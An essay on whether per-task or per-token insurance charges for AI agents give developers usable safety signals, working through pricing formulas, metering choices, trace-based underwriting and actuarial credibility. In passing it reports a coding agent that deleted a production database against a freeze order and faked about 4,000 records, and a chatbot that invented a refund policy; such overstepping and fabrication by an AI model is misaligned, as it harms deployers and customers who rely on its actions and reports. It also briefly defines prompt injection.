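# Do per-use insurance charges on AI give developers usable safety signals?

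## What a per-use risk charge is, and what would make it a safety signal

A per-use risk charge is an insurance cost that a buyer pays on each unit of use, such as a mile driven, a call to an AI model, or a task completed by an AI agent. (An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that plans and acts with little human oversight, for example by placing orders or changing a database.) A company selling an agent could buy cover from an insurer and include the cost in its price per task, so that customers pay for insurance with each task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes something of this kind, called "metered risk", which consists of a charge for each inference, meaning one run of the model, plus a premium for liability.

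Supporters of AI insurance expect it to improve safety as well as compensate victims. They argue that insurers profit by pricing risk accurately, so insurers will charge less to cover safer systems, and developers will invest in safety to get the lower price. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist say that fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia rewarded safe building and punished reckless building, and they expect insurance to do the same for AI. (Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which writes standards and risk models for AI insurance, and Trout works there, so all three have a stake in the answer.) Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on price in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a longer proposal whose authors work at insurers, AI companies and universities. They argue that pricing each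 system individually would make premiums an incentive to improve safety.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that leads firms to reduce the risk. In his reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) concedes that many conditions must be met before insurers will do so.

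The history that supporters cite shows that insurers can reduce harm, but it is weaker evidence that per-use charges do. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and after the Second World War they paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. These are examples of standards, research and politics rather than pricing. Similarly, an insurer that refuses to cover buildings without sprinklers can make buildings safer even if every owner pays the same rate.

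### Three companies behind one agent

The model developer trains the underlying AI model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the market for enterprise access to such models, according to Trout and colleagues. The agent builder turns a model into a product that carries out tasks. One agent builder is Replit, whose coding agent deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records despite instructions to freeze all changes. The deployer uses the product in its own operations. Air Canada, for example, deployed a chatbot that offered a customer a refund policy the airline did not have. The airline had to honour the policy, which cost it 812 Canadian dollars.

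One company can hold two or all three of these roles. Where the difference between model developer and agent builder does not matter, "AI developer" covers both. It often matters, because the company that takes the loss may be unable to fix the cause. The fault behind a bad task may lie in the model, in the permissions the agent builder gave the agent, or in the deployer's settings. Trout and colleagues think all three companies need insurance, both for damage to their own systems and for claims by other people.

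### How an insurer builds the charge

Take an agent that completes 1,000,000 tasks a month. One task in 100,000 causes a claim, and the average claim costs $2,000. The insurer should expect ten claims and $20,000 of losses a month. The task is the exposure unit, the quantity by which the insurer multiplies its price, and the expected loss on each unit is the chance of a claim times its average cost:

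1/100,000 × $2,000 = $0.02

An insurer has to charge more than the expected loss of 2 cents a task, because the premium also pays for expenses, capital, uncertainty and profit. That extra part is called the loading. If the loading is 35% of the premium, the remaining 65% has to cover the expected loss, so the charge is $0.02 ÷ 0.65, or about 3.1 cents a task. That comes to roughly $30,800 a month, of which $10,800 is loading.

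Trout and colleagues sketch a formula with the same structure. They multiply the size of a loss by its probability and by the amount of use, adjust the result for the system's design, the customer's sector and accumulation risk (the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once), and divide by one minus the profit margin. A loading of 35% may be low for such a new line of insurance. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting AI, builds its premium from expected loss plus loads for stress losses and expenses. It uses a central pricing multiplier of 2.95, which is a modelling assumption, not a market price.

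The loading also affects what a developer gains from making its AI safer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium with two terms. The first is the expected loss plus a margin. The second is a charge proportional to the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. A developer that halves the number of small mistakes but leaves rare disasters as likely as before will reduce the first term and may barely change the second.

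Nobody knows a new agent's claim rate, so an insurer begins with a class rate, the price it charges everyone in a group regardless of their own record. If customer-service agents as a group cause one claim per 100,000 tasks, the charge is 3.1 cents per task for every such agent, including one that is ten times safer than the rest. Experience rating then adjusts each policyholder's price to reflect its own claims. Insurers seldom base the price entirely on those claims. They give the policyholder's record a weight between 0 and 1, called its credibility, and give the remaining weight to the class rate.

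### Care and activity

The economist Steven Shavell, in his work on accident law, distinguished between care and activity. A driver can have fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. For an AI agent, care is how safely it does each task, and activity is how many tasks it does. A premium can affect either one, but a flat charge per task affects activity almost exclusively.

Suppose a firm runs *n* tasks and spends *s* on safety for each. Let *p(s)* be the chance of a claim on a task, which falls as *s* rises, and *L* the cost of a claim. A firm that bears its own losses faces an expected total of *n* × (*s* + *p(s)* × *L*), so it spends on safety for as long as an extra cent removes more than a cent of expected loss. If an insurer takes over the losses for a flat charge *t* per task, the total becomes *n* × (*s* + *t*). Safety spending no longer reduces any other cost,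 so the firm minimizes its total by spending nothing on safety. But the charge still adds *t* to the cost of every task, which gives the firm a reason to run fewer of them.

Moral hazard is the weaker motive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. Its size depends on the pricing rule and on who would have paid without insurance. Suppose the agent in the example could run an extra check before each risky action. This would cost half a cent per task and halve the number of claims.

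| Who bears the loss | Saving per task | Cost of the check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself, uninsured | 1.0 cent | 0.5 cents | +0.5 cents |
| An insurer, at a flat 3.1 cents | 0 | 0.5 cents | −0.5 cents |
| An insurer, at a price that follows the firm's own claim rate | 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents | +1.0 cent |
| Somebody else, with no insurance | 0 | 0.5 cents | −0.5 cents |

The saving in the third row is larger than the saving without insurance because the loading shrinks along with the expected loss. The third row somewhat overstates the saving, since part of an insurer's expense is fixed.

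Supporters and sceptics disagree mostly about which row describes AI companies today. If those companies already pay for the harm they cause, insurance at a flat price makes them less careful. Trout argues that they largely do not. They are in a race that favours capability over safety, their competitors capture much of the benefit of any safety research, and a large enough catastrophe would leave them insolvent and their victims unpaid. OpenAI's standard business terms also cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A flat charge does not make a company in the last row more careful, and it reduces the company's care only slightly because the company took little care to begin with.

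The flat charge does discourage low-value use. If a task is worth only 2 cents more to the deployer than it costs to run, a 3.1-cent charge makes it not worth running. If the deployer dropped 200,000 such tasks a month, claims would fall from ten to eight, even though the agent would be as error-prone as before. Trout counts this as a benefit. He accepts that insurers lose a way to reward precaution when they base premiums on crude proxies such as company size, but such premiums still rise with activity, and he thinks that could help slow the industry's race.

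This argument works only if the tasks that disappear are at least as dangerous as the ones that stay, and a flat charge doesn't ensure that. A model that is harmless in a test environment can be ruinous in a bank's payment system. When Xu and colleagues applied a single price per product to a simulated portfolio of customers, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per monitored task, while financial deployments received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. These amounts depend on loss figures that the researchers chose, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. It matches the usual pattern of adverse selection, in which riskier buyers take up cover that the insurer priced for the average buyer. As low-risk users leave, the average risk of those who remain goes up, and the insurer raises the price.

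### Five tests

A price difference is a usable safety signal for an AI developer if it meets five conditions.

1. It reaches the party able to fix the fault. A higher premium for the airline does not repair the model behind its chatbot unless the cost travels up the chain. Often nobody can say where it should travel: Trout and colleagues note that without proper logs it is frequently impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in the deployer's configuration.
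2. It depends on that party's own safety. Suppose ten developers of equal size share a class rate and one of them halves its claims. The class average falls by 5%, which saves that developer about $1,500 a month instead of the $15,400 its work was worth, and each of its nine competitors saves the same $1,500.
3. It arrives in time. The length of task that agents can finish unaided doubles about every four months, by the estimate that Trout and colleagues use. A price that changes once a year would lag three doublings behind.
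4. It is large enough to act on. At $15,400 a month, a safety project costing $1 million would need more than five years to pay for itself, in a field where few products last that long unchanged. Nuclear insurers' price differences reach about 40% and cyber insurers' discounts about 25%. On a 3.1-cent charge those come to 1.2 cents and 0.8 cents.
5. It shows what to fix. A bill that rises from 3.1 to 4 cents contains no diagnosis. A discount for a named safeguard does. Trout and colleagues give the case of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Some defences block it by design and others merely try to detect it, and they want underwriters to price the two differently.

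The flat charge in the example fails the second condition, so it would not be a safety signal even if it met the others. A charge that varies with each developer's claims can still fail the conditions on timing or size. Insurers also have tools besides price, such as audits and minimum standards. If an audit shows a developer what to repair, that information comes from the audit, even if the premium later changes.

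### The market at the end of 2026

Most AI risk currently has no separate price. Companies have cyber, professional and general liability policies that never mention AI but may still cover AI losses, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, silent cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. A company with silent cover can double its use of agents, or switch to a much worse one, without any change in its premium until an insurer notices. Its premium is therefore a weaker signal than even the flat charge, which at least grows with use. The cover is also uncertain. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think-tank study that found silent wording could leave claims in dispute across several kinds of policy.

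Insurers have responded mainly by writing exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which publishes standard wording for US insurers, issued three forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and completed work. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

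An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG filed one and said it had no current plans to use it, and in July a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed could not yet say how widely insurers would apply the forms. In August, 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*), and by September the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability cover (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). For a deployer with assets to lose, an exclusion restores the first row of the table, where the firm pays for its own accidents and has every reason to prevent them. This puts pressure on the AI developer only if the deployer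 can switch suppliers or bargain.

A few insurers sell dedicated AI cover. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. It pays when, among other triggers, an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Testudo, a start-up, sells cover for generative AI, a market its chief executive described to S&P Global as a "fairly unique niche". According to CSIS, the specialty products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, while lawsuits run into billions. As is usual in commercial insurance, most of this cover is sold as a one-year policy, and the insurer sets the price at the start. Harbor, which raised $10 million in October, plans something closer to continuous supervision. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs,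 block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

No insurer appears to charge for AI-agent cover by the call or by the task. The English-language trade press describes none, though China may be different, since its government has announced measures to expand AI insurance for businesses. The nearest working example is Roamly's car insurance, which charges about 31 cents for each mile driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Roamly reads the mileage from the car's telemetry, the data it reports automatically (Coverager, *Roamly launches FSD insurance*). The car's user pays the charge, not Tesla.

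Other arrangements resemble a per-use risk charge but don't fully qualify as one. American Express promised in April 2026 to protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). Its *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as a future commitment by the company, with no premium on each purchase. ElevenLabs offers an insured voice agent. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Wasted Insurance Opportunity in AI Subscriptions* describes hypothetical cover sold as an add-on at the checkout of an AI subscription. For large companies, it suggests adjustments for usage at renewal rather than with each task.

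Xu and colleagues offer the most detailed design for pricing by the task, which would price each monitored combination of customer, task and record of the agent's actions. They state that their method is not an insurance product, and they had to test it largely on simulated customers because no body of settled claims against AI agents exists yet. Insurers estimate exposure from company size or revenue, but Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, such as by the number of calls or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

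## What to meter: tokens, calls, tasks or actions

An insurer that charges by use has to decide what to count. The ideal exposure unit rises and falls with expected losses, and the insurer and the customer can measure it without much argument. Company revenue, the usual choice, is easy to measure because firms already report it, but it tracks expected losses poorly. Trout and colleagues compare a firm that occasionally runs a bot to summarize internal documents with a firm that runs fleets of customer-service agents across all its products. If the two have the same revenue, an insurer that counts revenue assigns them the same exposure.

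### Tokens and calls

Tokens are the easiest replacement, since model developers already count them for billing. But a token count measures how much text the model processed, which is only loosely related to how much work the agent did. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to code), token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times as high as at the 10th. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Much of the count is repetition, because an agent resends the conversation so far at every step. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

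Commits don't measure risk, and many of those tokens may have been useful, since the engineers also used agents for planning and research. Still, a per-token premium would vary greatly between weeks that produced similar amounts of new code.

Some of the variation in token use comes from the model. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Among these models, which are now old, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking also held on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so it reflects how the models work rather than harder problems. A charge per token would make a model that uses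 more tokens more expensive to insure, whether or not it was more dangerous.

Charging per token would also penalize some safety work. Suppose an agent builder adds a second pass to check each refund before the model sends it. The check raises token use by 30% and halves the number of mistaken refunds. At a fixed rate per token, the premium also rises by 30%.

Trout and colleagues recommend tokens or API calls as measures of exposure, but in an appendix they list the flaws of token counts. Reasoning models inflate the count by writing out long working before they answer, more efficient models shrink it, and providers count tokens differently. The appendix also shows how much the choice of unit matters. Trout and colleagues use an index of several usage measures to estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level by 2025. Without weekly ChatGPT users in the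 index, the figure is 11%. An insurer following the second index would cut its rate per unit much further, even though the incidents are the same.

Metering API calls, meaning individual requests to the model, has similar problems. One refund might take three calls or thirty. In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch suggest premiums that rise with each call or decision. (Szpruch is also one of Trout's co-authors.) They also propose lower prices for safer systems, but that requires a separate mechanism from counting calls.

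A model developer also cannot easily convert calls into tasks. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group customers' separate API requests into sessions. It can do so for its own coding product, where it also builds the agent.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose two companies each put a billion tokens a month through the same model. One uses it to summarize documents for staff, and the other lets it issue refunds.

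| | Document summaries | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Tasks a month | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Claims a month | 1 | 50 |
| Average claim | $1,000 | $400 |
| Expected loss a month | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per million tokens | $1 | $20 |

A single rate that covered both companies' losses would be $10.50 per million tokens, before loading. Each company would pay $10,500 a month, although one has expected losses of $1,000 and the other $20,000. Charging by the task would still charge them equally, because both complete 50,000 tasks. Their losses differ because an employee may notice a bad summary before it does any harm, while a bad refund loses money as soon as it is paid.

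The insurer can set a different rate for each job. The rate then reflects most of the information about risk and safety, and the meter only scales it with usage. If the developer halves the number of wrong refunds, the expected loss falls by $10,000 a month while the tokens and tasks stay the same, so the price reflects the improvement only if the insurer lowers the rate.

### Tasks and actions

A task is closer than a token to what the customer is buying, and the agent builder can usually count tasks. The policy has to define where a task begins and ends, or a builder could bundle ten refunds into one task and pay once. It should also count unfinished tasks, because an agent can delete a database halfway through a job it never completes.

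Counting single actions is more precise, but most actions are harmless. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, which are actions such as running code or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A flat charge per action would therefore collect about 99% of the premium from actions that someone could probably undo. If the insurer charged only for irreversible actions, the agent builder would have a reason to add an undo function or a draft stage. Of the counts considered here, only this one could reward safer design without a change in the rate.

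Metering irreversible actions would still miss some harms and misjudge others. An agent that reads a confidential file and passes on its contents can cause harm without altering anything. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a hypothetical claims adjuster's agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. The meter would count that email the same as a newsletter. The 0.8% is also uncertain, because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data and the company could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were real or simulated.

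### The formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

Trout and colleagues combine a measure of use with several adjustments to the rate:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The refund agent can serve as an example, with invented adjustments.

- **Severity** is the average cost of an incident, here $400. Trout and colleagues would estimate it from records of AI incidents and from similar accidents without AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, gives an idea of the worst losses.
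- **Probability** is the chance of a claim per unit of use, here 1 in 1,000. Until insurers have enough claims to measure it, Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations, which simulate the agent's working conditions and count its failures.
- **Exposure** is the amount of use, here 50,000 refunds. Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss of $20,000.
- **System specification** covers features that correlate with risk even if nobody can say exactly how much they add. Examples are whether the agent faces customers and whether it carries out actions or only recommends them. Suppose this agent needs approval for large refunds and gets a factor of 0.9.
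- **Sector** reflects the higher cost of errors in some industries. Suppose the agent works for a bank, with a factor of 1.2.
- **Accumulation loading** allows for one fault that hits many policyholders together. Trout and colleagues think this risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow. Suppose it adds 10%.

With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $20,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = $26,400 a month, or about 53 cents a refund. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, which a real premium would have to cover. If a new evaluation finds half as many failures, the premium falls to $13,200 a month. This drop is the kind of safety signal supporters want, and it comes entirely from the probability term.

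The case for metering usage is about how to measure exposure. Trout and colleagues argue that with metering, light users would stop subsidizing heavy ones, which would make cover affordable for deployments that are too expensive to insure under flat pricing. They also expect usage to be easy to measure, as it is when commercial vehicles report their driving data. The argument against using revenue to measure exposure is sound, because almost any count of use will track a company's growing use of agents better than revenue does.

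It's less clear that tokens or calls should be the replacement. The probability has to use the same unit as the exposure term, and evaluations normally count failures per task. An insurer that meters tasks can use those failure rates directly, but one that meters tokens has to convert them using the number of tokens per task, which varies between models and even between runs of the same model.

The formula can also count a safeguard twice. If the evaluators tested the refund agent with its approval rule on, the failure rate already reflects the rule, and the 0.9 factor gives a second discount for it. The insurer would have to test the agent without the rule or drop the factor.

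### Pricing each logged task

Xu and colleagues go further and price the individual job, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. Their exposure unit is the customer-task-trace episode, which combines a customer, a category of task and a trace, the ordered log of the agent's actions. They argue that automation is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and any risk the customer keeps, so the premium has to reflect the specific job.

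Their method turns a log into an expected claim in five steps.

1. A program sorts each tool call into one of nine classes, such as read, write, message, financial or delete. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment, so that a customer or claims adjuster can check the result.
2. Each action gets a score for irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. The program multiplies this by a weighted sum of four other scores: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, how early the action came, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it. An action that changes nothing therefore scores zero.
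3. The risk score for the whole log, *R*, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the worst fifth of actions. This keeps a long run of harmless steps from hiding one dangerous step.
4. A formula turns *R* into a chance of failure: *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(3 − 6*R*)).
5. The method multiplies *p* by the size of the loss, which depends on the task and on what the customer has at stake. It then applies the deductible and policy limit, and a discount if the log leaves the cause in doubt.

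The premium is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus $50 for administration, plus a tail charge. In the main example, the tail charge is 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

In that example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then migrates a live database. Only two of the ten logged actions change anything. One is an edit, which scores 0.081, and the other is the migration, which scores 0.621. The calculated chance of failure is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, including a tail charge of about $5,500.

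Few customers would pay $12,324 to insure one routine migration, and the figure is sensitive to small choices. Xu and colleagues treat the migration alone as the worst fifth of the log, but a fifth of ten actions is two, and averaging the migration with the edit would cut the estimated chance of failure to about 13%. The formula also has a floor, so an agent that only reads files still gets a 4.7% chance of failure.

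Even so, the tail charge may be too small. In simulations with the same multiplier of 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of periods, not counting outside capital or reinsurance. Raising the multiplier to 1.0 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined role, meaning fixed kinds of task, limited permissions and comparable logs. They show that using customer and log data, instead of setting a single price per product, reduces squared pricing error by Δ, the variance in expected loss across customers and logs for the same product. If expected loss were the same across all of them, Δ would be zero and the extra data would not reduce the error.

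The second part, their Theorem 1, accounts for the insurer having to learn prices from a limited number of past episodes. Chance errors in the pricing model's estimates grow with *d*, the number of features it uses. With other factors fixed, the number of comparable episodes that guarantees an improvement grows roughly in proportion to *d* ÷ Δ², so doubling the features roughly doubles that number and halving Δ roughly quadruples it. A role keeps *d* small, but for an agent that can do anything, the list of relevant features has no obvious end, and past logs may have little in common with the next one.

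The theorem gives conditions under which log-based pricing is sure to beat a flat price, but it doesn't prove that log-based pricing must fail when those conditions aren't met. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method works only for agents with defined roles, not for general-purpose agents. They also make a practical point, which seems at least as important, that customers can't know which activities the premium covers if the agent has no defined role. The restriction favours developers who build agents for a specific job, such as handling refunds, over those who sell a model through an API for any purpose.

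### What the results rest on

In a simulated portfolio with four types of customer and four categories of task, charging one price per product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode. Pricing from the logs cut the error to $569. Pricing from the logs is easier here than in practice because the simulation draws a true chance of failure for each episode, then generates the action scores from that number plus noise. The pricing rule thus recovers information the researchers put into the logs. The simulation also takes its failure rates from published benchmarks and treats every failure as a loss, which helps explain why the errors run to thousands of dollars per task.

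Real logs were much less informative. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their score on 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, the score rated the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A failed coding task is also only a stand-in for an insurance claim, since most failures don't cause a loss large enough for anyone to file one.

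A further test used 1,000 of the real logs and withheld one type of customer at a time. For financial customers, the hardest case, the method's average error was $1,890, compared with $6,080 under a flat price. This shows that the method can work for a type of customer it was not calibrated on. But only 41 of the logs came from that group, and the researchers used their own rules to assign customers and dollar losses to the logs.

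Xu and colleagues also had a second expert audit 300 labels from real logs, and the expert accepted 295 unchanged. The expert was checking suggested labels rather than labelling from scratch, which makes agreement more likely. In the review, the reasoning for a loss was rated fully convincing in 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. These results are decent evidence that the rules produce sensible categories. They help little in judging whether a given log should carry an expected loss of $600 or $6,000, because there were no real claims to compare against.

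The results do support the weaker conclusion that one price per product will be badly wrong if customers' potential losses differ as much as Xu and colleagues assume. They also tested rules that stop risky actions before they cause a loss, and these rules reduced the worst simulated losses where pricing alone did not.

### Whose safety the price reflects

More accurate prices are not necessarily better signals for the model developer. In the simulation, the average claim is about 120 times larger for financial work than for document work (about $501,000 versus $4,100), while failure is about twice as likely (15% versus 7%). Most of the difference in price therefore comes from what the deployer asks the agent to do and how much money is at stake, neither of which the model developer controls.

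The agent builder has more influence. Suppose the builder in the database example makes the migration reversible, and its irreversibility score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the value Xu and colleagues give a database insertion with rollback. The chance of failure under their formula falls from 22% to 7%, and the expected loss falls from $6,453 to about $2,000. This comes close to a usable safety signal for the builder, because the price depends on the builder's own work and can change with the next task, and the builder can see in the log which action was expensive.

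Suppose the model developer releases a new model that botches half as many migrations. The log may contain the same reads, edit and migration as before. If so, the price stays the same, because the score depends mainly on the kind of action the agent took and hardly at all on whether it was the right one. The uncertainty score could pick up part of the improvement if the insurer sampled the model several times and compared its choices, but the SWE-smith logs record only single runs. Otherwise, the price won't reflect the improvement until the insurer recalibrates the formula with new results.

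An insurer could try to isolate the model's contribution by comparing models within the same type of customer and category of task. Four types of customer, four categories of task and three model developers would make 48 groups. A portfolio with ten claims a month would average about one claim per group every five months.

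## Scarce loss data: how long a safer system waits for a lower price

An insurer that learns about safety from claims has to collect enough of them to rule out luck. In the earlier example, an agent completes 1,000,000 tasks a month and causes ten claims, at a charge of 3.1 cents a task. Suppose the agent builder releases a version that fails half as often, and the next three months bring 15 claims instead of 30. An insurer that took that record at face value would halve the charge, but one that followed the usual actuarial convention would cut it by about 6%.

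### The 1,082-claim standard

As a formula, with *Z* for the credibility of the policyholder's own record, experience rating is:

new rate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × class rate

The textbook chapter *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces the convention for setting *Z* to Mowbray's 1914 paper on workers' compensation insurance. The actuary first decides how many claims are enough for full weight, a *Z* of 1. A common choice is the number at which the claim count has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its true average.

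Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows where the number comes from. If claims occur independently and at a steady rate, a record that averages *m* claims has a standard deviation of √*m*. When *m* is large, about 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The actuary therefore needs 1.645 × √*m* to be at most 5% of *m*:

*m* ≥ (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

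With fewer than 1,082 claims, the weight is √(number of claims / 1,082). This keeps random variation in the price as small as it would be with 1,082 claims.

For the improved agent, *Z* is √(15 ÷ 1,082), or about 0.12. The agent's own rate is half the class rate, so the charge falls by 0.12 × 50%, or about 6%, to 2.9 cents. That saves roughly $1,800 a month, although the improvement is worth $15,400. Waiting longer helps only slowly:

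| Time since release | Claims | Weight | Price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 0.12 | 6% |
| 1 year | 60 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 4.5 years | 270 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 18 years | 1,080 | 1.00 | 50% |

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes all claims are the same size. When sizes vary, the insurer needs more claims to estimate their total cost. In an example from a Casualty Actuarial Society training handout (2012), the standard deviation of claim sizes is 1.5 times their average. At that ratio, the standard rises from 1,082 claims to 1,082 × (1 + 1.5²), or about 3,500, and the agent's 15 claims justify a price cut of only 3%.

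Under this convention, even an agent with no claims may get no discount. Insurers usually calculate the weight from the number of claims they received, because they don't know the true average, and zero claims gives a weight of zero. If an insurer instead used the 30 claims it expected, the improved agent would get an 8% cut and an agent with no claims would get 17%.

Pooling customers shortens the wait far more. Suppose 100 similar customers use the same agent, and the new version causes 1,500 claims in three months instead of 3,000. The weight reaches 1, and the insurer can halve the charge after one quarter, but only if it rates the version of the agent rather than each customer separately. An agent builder with many customers could get a quick signal, while a small competitor with an equally good fix would wait for years.

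Pooling works less well if the claims aren't independent. One flaw in a shared agent can cause the same bad refund at many customers at once. If claims arrive in batches of ten, the standard rises tenfold to about 10,800. The 1,500 pooled claims then get a weight of 0.37, and the charge falls 19%.

### How much of the delay is convention

Fifteen claims against an expected 30 are already strong evidence that the agent has improved. If it had not, the chance of 15 or fewer would be about 1 in 500. An insurer with 500 such customers should expect one record that good each quarter by luck. That justifies some caution, but a price cut of only 6% is hard to justify when the builder has also announced a new version.

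The 5% and the 90% are the actuary's choices. If the actuary accepted an error of 10% instead of 5%, the standard would drop to 271 claims and the agent's price cut would double to 12%. A stricter standard limits random price changes. An unchanged agent that averages 30 claims a quarter will typically miss that average by five or six, so its unweighted charge would move by about 18%. A developer trying to learn from those movements would mostly see noise. Credibility weighting removes much of the noise, but it shrinks the price changes from real improvements by the same proportion.

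A Bayesian insurer could move faster. It would start with a belief about how much claim rates really differ between agents in the class, and then update that belief with each agent's record. Suppose it thinks that true rates have a standard deviation of 50% around the class average. If it describes the spread with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for claim rates, its estimate after *n* claims against *E* expected is

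class rate × (*k* + *n*) ÷ (*k* + *E*)

where *k* is 1 divided by the square of the spread. A spread of 50% makes *k* equal to 4. The estimate for the improved agent is then 19/34 of the class rate, a cut of 44%.

| Believed spread between agents | *k* | Price cut after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 44% |
| 20% | 25 | 27% |
| 10% | 100 | 12% |
| 7% | 204 | 6% |

The 1,082-claim convention thus gives about the same answer as assuming that agents in the class differ by only 7%, an assumption that is hard to defend for AI. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had built different safeguards.

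Actuaries have a similar method called Bühlmann credibility. It sets the weight by comparing the randomness within each policyholder's record with the real differences between policyholders. An insurer needs records from many policyholders to estimate those differences. A new AI insurer has to guess the differences, perhaps with help from test scores.

The convention is also weaker in a new market, because the textbook's argument for the square root depends on the class rate having almost no error. An AI insurer's class rate may be little better than a guess, yet it gets 88% of the weight in the example. This keeps the price stable, but possibly at the wrong level.

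### Failures too rare to count

Neither method works well for a failure that almost never happens. Suppose the agent also wipes a customer's financial records once in every 100 million tasks, at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss is 2 cents a task, as much as all the ordinary claims together. The agent completes three million tasks in three months, and there is a 97% chance that it wipes no records in that time.

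After such a clean record, the insurer can use the statistical rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the chance of failure on each task is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* clean tasks, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3 ÷ *n*. For three million clean tasks, the upper limit is one failure in a million, which is 100 times the true rate. At that confidence level, the insurer knows only that severe failures cost between $0 and $2 a task on average.

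To bring the limit down to one in 100 million, the insurer needs 300 million tasks without a severe failure. One customer would take 25 years to supply them, and 100 customers would take three months. But an agent whose true rate is one severe failure in 100 million tasks would average three over that many tasks, and would have only a 5% chance of having none.

Showing that a new version has halved severe failures is harder still. Evidence as strong as 15 claims against 30 would take three billion tasks, or two and a half years of work for all 100 customers. A claims-based price will therefore not reflect the removal of a severe fault for years, and may not reflect a new one until the first disaster. Insurers have to price such faults mainly on judgement, and the cost of a single failure may also be rising.

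### Settlement times and new versions

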